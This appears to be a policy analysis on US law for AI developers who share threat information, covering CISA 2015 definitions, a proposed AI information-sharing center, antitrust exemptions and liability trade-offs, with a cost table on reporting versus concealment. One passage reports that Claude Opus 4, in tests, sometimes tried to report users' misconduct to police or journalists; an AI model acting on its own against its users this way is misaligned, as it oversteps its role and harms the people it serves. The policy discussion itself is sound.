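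The episode shows that developers will bring the government a serious discovery even when their legal protection is incomplete. It is much weaker evidence that they would report their own failures, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that other people had designed and the companies could expect credit for finding them. The developer with six weeks of unread alarms would expect lawsuits if it reported its failure.

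Even a report that reflects well on a company can lead to new demands on it. The NSA has reportedly asked leading AI companies to pause their codebreaking research, according to 정, though it is unclear whether the request was a response to this disclosure. Such a request has no legal force by itself, but after what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might not feel free to refuse.

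## Proposed protections for AI developers

Unlike a presidential memorandum, an act of Congress can bar lawsuits, bind state officials and protect a report long after the president who asked for it has left office. By December 2026, lawmakers and researchers had proposed several changes to the law for AI developers. Most would make it safer for developers to share information with each other, but would do less for a developer that tells the government about its own failure.

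### Naming AI threats in CISA 2015

The smallest proposal would rewrite a few definitions in CISA 2015. In the March 2026 CNAS article, Spencer Michaels, Janet Egan and Michael Daniel argued that the law may already cover some AI threats, but that companies can't be sure which ones and therefore withhold information. Homeland Security's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, still doesn't mention AI.

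The main example in these proposals is distillation. An amended law could protect the sharing of its typical signs, such as unusual query patterns, API abuse, and coordinated groups of accounts that extract answers. It could also expressly cover defensive techniques. A developer that caught a rival collecting millions of ordinary answers could then report the accounts without first having to argue that those answers are confidential.

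The definition would need care, because a loose one would let developers pass details about honest customers to competitors and the FBI. A startup that tests its product with a million automated questions, for example, also produces unusual patterns. A House bill could produce a definition for Congress to use in CISA 2015. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to write voluntary standards against foreign distillation. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from normal collaboration on open models.

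The amendment would do little for the hypothetical developer that missed six weeks of attacks. The new wording might cover more of the prompts, but the explanation of why nobody read the alarms describes the developer's conduct, which none of the CNAS examples would cover.

An amendment would also depend on CISA 2015 remaining in force. A bipartisan House discussion draft on AI from June 2026 would extend the law through fiscal year 2035, according to ArcaMax, but an extension alone would leave the 2015 definitions unchanged. Homeland Security could revise its guidance without waiting for Congress, which would reassure some lawyers, although a court could disagree with the guidance.

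### An information-sharing center for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI ISAC. Homeland Security would lead the center, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, to share warnings about AI threats across critical infrastructure. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that the center include representatives of the AI industry, since developers often see attacks first. The plan had not settled whether industry would be represented.

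The center does not appear to have opened by December 2026. In March, CNAS still listed it among projects that need years of planning. Such planning is difficult when the law the center would depend on keeps expiring. Gold Eagle has since taken on part of the work on software flaws.

It is also unclear who would run the center. CISA is the natural candidate within Homeland Security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. But the White House left CISA out of its AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) relays experts' warnings that this omission could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

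Whether the center is private or run by Homeland Security affects its members' legal protection. Most ISACs are private bodies. A developer that shares an indicator with a private ISAC keeps its immunity under CISA 2015, and the government doesn't receive the indicator until the ISAC or a member passes it on. If Homeland Security ran the center, each report would go straight to the federal government. The developer would then have immunity only if the department made the center part of its official channel. Six other agencies would probably then get copies too.

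A private center with attached government staff might suit developers better. The hypothetical developer could give it the server addresses and the date of the first attack, and the center could warn hospitals and banks through their own ISACs. The developer would be less willing to explain the unread alarms, because the other members would be its competitors. They could easily guess which company had sent the report and use the lapse to win its customers.

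An ISAC also can't broaden the law that protects it, so members who discussed a way to bypass a safeguard against biological weapons would almost certainly not be protected, whoever ran the center.

### Why rivals fear antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses plus legal fees. If two developers shared information about suspicious accounts and then closed them, they would probably defeat a lawsuit accusing them of a boycott, but the case might take years and require them to hand over emails.

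Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this fear is a central reason developers don't work together more. The article comes from people who helped develop the antitrust bill discussed below and so have an interest in the argument. But it cites supporting testimony from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole is well placed to know, because the Forum exists partly to host such conversations. The article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from collaborating.

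The Forum's members share some information under an agreement announced in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and worrying new capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A contract like this can set rules for how members handle each other's reports, but it can't prevent a court from demanding the reports or make an illegal agreement legal. It also leaves out SpaceXAI and every startup, so an attacker banned by all six members can try another company that never received the warning.

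In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. The withdrawal didn't change the law, but company lawyers could no longer reassure executives by pointing to the guidelines' explanation of how the agencies would judge collaborations outside a "safety zone." The zone generally covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market, so it offered little to the leading AI developers, who would exceed that share.

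Companies can still ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter. Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow to help during an attack. Updated guidance could help, as it did in 2014, when both agencies said antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress still thought a statute was necessary and passed CISA 2015 twenty months later. Just Security acknowledges that the statute may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, but it made the law clearer.

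In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He may well be right about the law, but companies also fear the cost of defending a case they would win. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit gives company lawyers another reason to limit contact between engineers at different firms, even though it isn't about threat sharing.

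### The Latta amendment

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption for work on AI security. The text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would let two or more companies do the following:

1. Exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively to deal with that risk.
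2. Coordinate strategies to reduce such a risk by delaying or limiting the release, use or development of AI, after written notice to the Attorney General and the FTC.

The covered risks go beyond computer security. They include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a loss of human control over a model. They also include theft or weaponization of a model by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and some kinds of unauthorized access, including distillation. Developers could therefore discuss the biological safeguard that CISA 2015 does not cover.

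Good faith has a fairly strict meaning here. "Exclusively" allows only insubstantial use for other purposes, and a company that claims the exemption must prove its good faith and its purpose. The amendment also requires a company that receives information to have reasonable internal controls on how its staff use it, which amount to a small firewall inside the company. Suppose Anthropic gives Google a list of accounts that distilled Claude. Google's security team could look for the same people among Google's customers, but Google might lose the exemption if its sales team could also open the list.

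The first part of the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts. Two developers could exchange evidence about an account and then decide separately to ban its owner. If they agreed on the ban, a plaintiff could still call it a boycott. The developers might instead rely on the second part, which covers limits on "use" and has no such exclusion. They would have to notify the government first, but the amendment sets no waiting period.

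Officials could use a notice, and anything derived from it that would reveal its substance, only to seek an injunction under the amendment. CISA 2015 has no comparable clause on derived information. But the protection applies only to these notices, not to ordinary threat reports.

The amendment also contains a large exception. Companies lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that they are not acting in good faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Officials could apparently remove the protection on their own, so developers who remember the export controls of June 2026 might not trust it.

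The amendment doesn't name the bill it would have changed. It was probably the annual defense bill, which is long enough to have a seventeenth title and which senators had made a similar effort to amend. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. No version appears to have become law by early December.

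On July 23 Latta joined three other lawmakers from both parties in introducing the exemption as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The House version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). The new bill drops the FTC from the notice procedure and no longer lets officials end the exemption on their own. The Attorney General can get an injunction if the companies fail to prove good faith, or if the government shows that the companies' plan would probably increase AI security risks overall. This makes it much clearer what companies would have to prove and to whom.

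Under either text, the hypothetical developer could tell its rivals right away how the attackers had disguised their tasks. The exemption would not affect an FTC case over misleading claims about monitoring, or suits by victims and by people whose data was in the logs. It also would not keep a report to CAISI or the FBI from being used in those cases. Even in an antitrust case, the exemption is only an affirmative defense, so a company may have to litigate much of the case before benefiting from it.

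### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

The exemption's critics have mostly attacked the idea of a coordinated slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for antitrust permission for rivals to slow development together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded, in what he said was his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

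The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new releases need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

These objections are much weaker against threat sharing. Customers have less to choose from if developers agree to delay their models, but they lose nothing when one developer warns another about a stolen access key. Congress could pass the first part of Latta's exemption and vote on the second separately.

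The bill's supporters can reasonably reply, as Just Security argues, that limiting a new model to trusted partners can delay distillation only if every company with a comparable model does the same, because a Chinese developer needs access to just one. This supports allowing some coordinated delays, but it doesn't explain why warnings should wait until Congress settles the harder question. Health-ISAC, which represents hospitals and other health organizations, supports the bill because it would remove barriers to sharing information about threats, as its president said in a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), but the first part of the bill would remove those barriers on its own.

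### If companies stop volunteering

Egan and colleagues doubt that voluntary sharing will be enough, because the disadvantages for developers will probably grow. For example, Anthropic was criticized after it disclosed that, in tests, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests showed that other companies' models did this too, but Anthropic had at first appeared to be the only company with the problem because it had looked for it and published what it found.

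They also describe a frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. The account is secondhand and doesn't name the company, but it is more useful than a general statement that companies are afraid, because it describes advice against a specific kind of cooperation.

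Egan and colleagues mainly propose a backup plan, in which the White House would work out in advance how to require developers to share information and test for dangerous capabilities if voluntary methods fail. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. President Biden applied it to AI developers in a 2023 order, which critics said stretched the law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the act had lapsed when Egan and colleagues wrote. They also suggest that the White House consider liability protections as an incentive to share.

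Another proposal is for Congress to protect whistleblowers. This could change the hypothetical developer's decision even if nobody used the law. Everyone who worked on the log review would know about the six weeks, and any of them could tell the government. The company's lawyers would then have to assume a higher chance of detection when they weighed reporting against staying silent.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view of voluntary methods. It compared four ways to improve security at AI developers and rated self-regulation with voluntary collaboration low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance. That approach did well only on limiting the burden on companies. The ratings are judgments based on seven existing security regimes, interviews and a literature review. They concern security practices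 in general, so they are weak evidence about whether a developer would report an attack once it knew that the report was safe.

### Proposals to make developers pay more

In the fall of 2026, other members of Congress wanted to increase developers' legal risks. Several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when somebody misuses it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. About a week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day.

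Supporters of these protections say that officials won't learn about dangers if companies expect to be penalized for reporting them. Opponents say that companies have less reason to prevent dangers if they can avoid the consequences. Both can be right, because preventing a danger and reporting it are separate decisions.

Suppose the hypothetical developer could have prevented its lapse by spending $3 million on staff to read the alarms. For the lapse, a regulator could fine it $10 million and victims could win $20 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 25 percent chance that the lapse will be exposed. A law that protects only the report would save the developer the fine but would not shield it from the victims' suits.

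| Rule | Cost if it reports | Average cost if it stays silent | Does it report? | Was the staff worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $30 million | $7.5 million | No | Yes |
| Reporting cancels the fine and the suits | Nothing | $7.5 million | Yes | No |
| The law protects only the report | $20 million | $7.5 million | No | Yes |
| The same, with a 40 percent chance of exposure and double fines and damages for concealment | $20 million | $24 million | Yes | Yes |

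Full immunity has the effect opponents fear, because the developer can save $3 million on staff, report the attack afterwards and pay nothing. Greater liability would strengthen the incentive to prevent a lapse but also the incentive to hide one. If Congress doubled what victims could win and changed nothing else, silence would cost the developer $12.5 million on average, giving it more reason to prevent a lapse. But reporting would cost $50 million, so the developer would have even more to gain from silence.

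### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

A narrow law would bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report and any analysis that staff wrote only for it. The developer's logs and other original records would stay available to anyone with a legal right to them. Victims could sue over the missed attacks, and a regulator could investigate if a victim complained.

Protecting a developer's report works well when nobody has been hurt yet, because the protection doesn't excuse any harm. For example, the developer may have found a way around its own safeguard before attackers did, or a flaw in another company's software. In such cases it mainly fears regulators, rivals and bad publicity, and the public benefits from an early warning.

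It works less well for the six weeks. A useful warning includes the date of the first attack, and victims who know that date can sue. Even if a court kept the report out of evidence, they would still know what to ask for. In the table, the developer therefore doesn't report under the narrow law until Congress also makes concealment more expensive and easier to detect. If the suits cost only $2 million, the narrow law would be enough by itself, since reporting would cost $2 million and silence $3 million on average. But the lapse would also cost the developer a little less, so even narrow protection slightly weakens the reason to prevent it.

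Congress would also have to decide whether regulators could make derivative use of a report, meaning use it as a lead to find other evidence. If they could do so freely, the protection would do little for developers. If the law banned every investigation that might have started with a report, a careless developer could report everything and later claim that its report had tainted any case against it. One compromise would require an agency to prove that it had an independent source only if its investigators, or someone who briefed them, had seen the report.

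The senators have called for criminal liability for failing to prevent misuse. CISA 2015 lists the crimes that officials may use an indicator to prosecute, and this new crime wouldn't be on the list unless Congress added it. Adding it could make prosecutions easier, but it would also give the engineers who know why the alarms went unread a personal reason to leave that out of the report.
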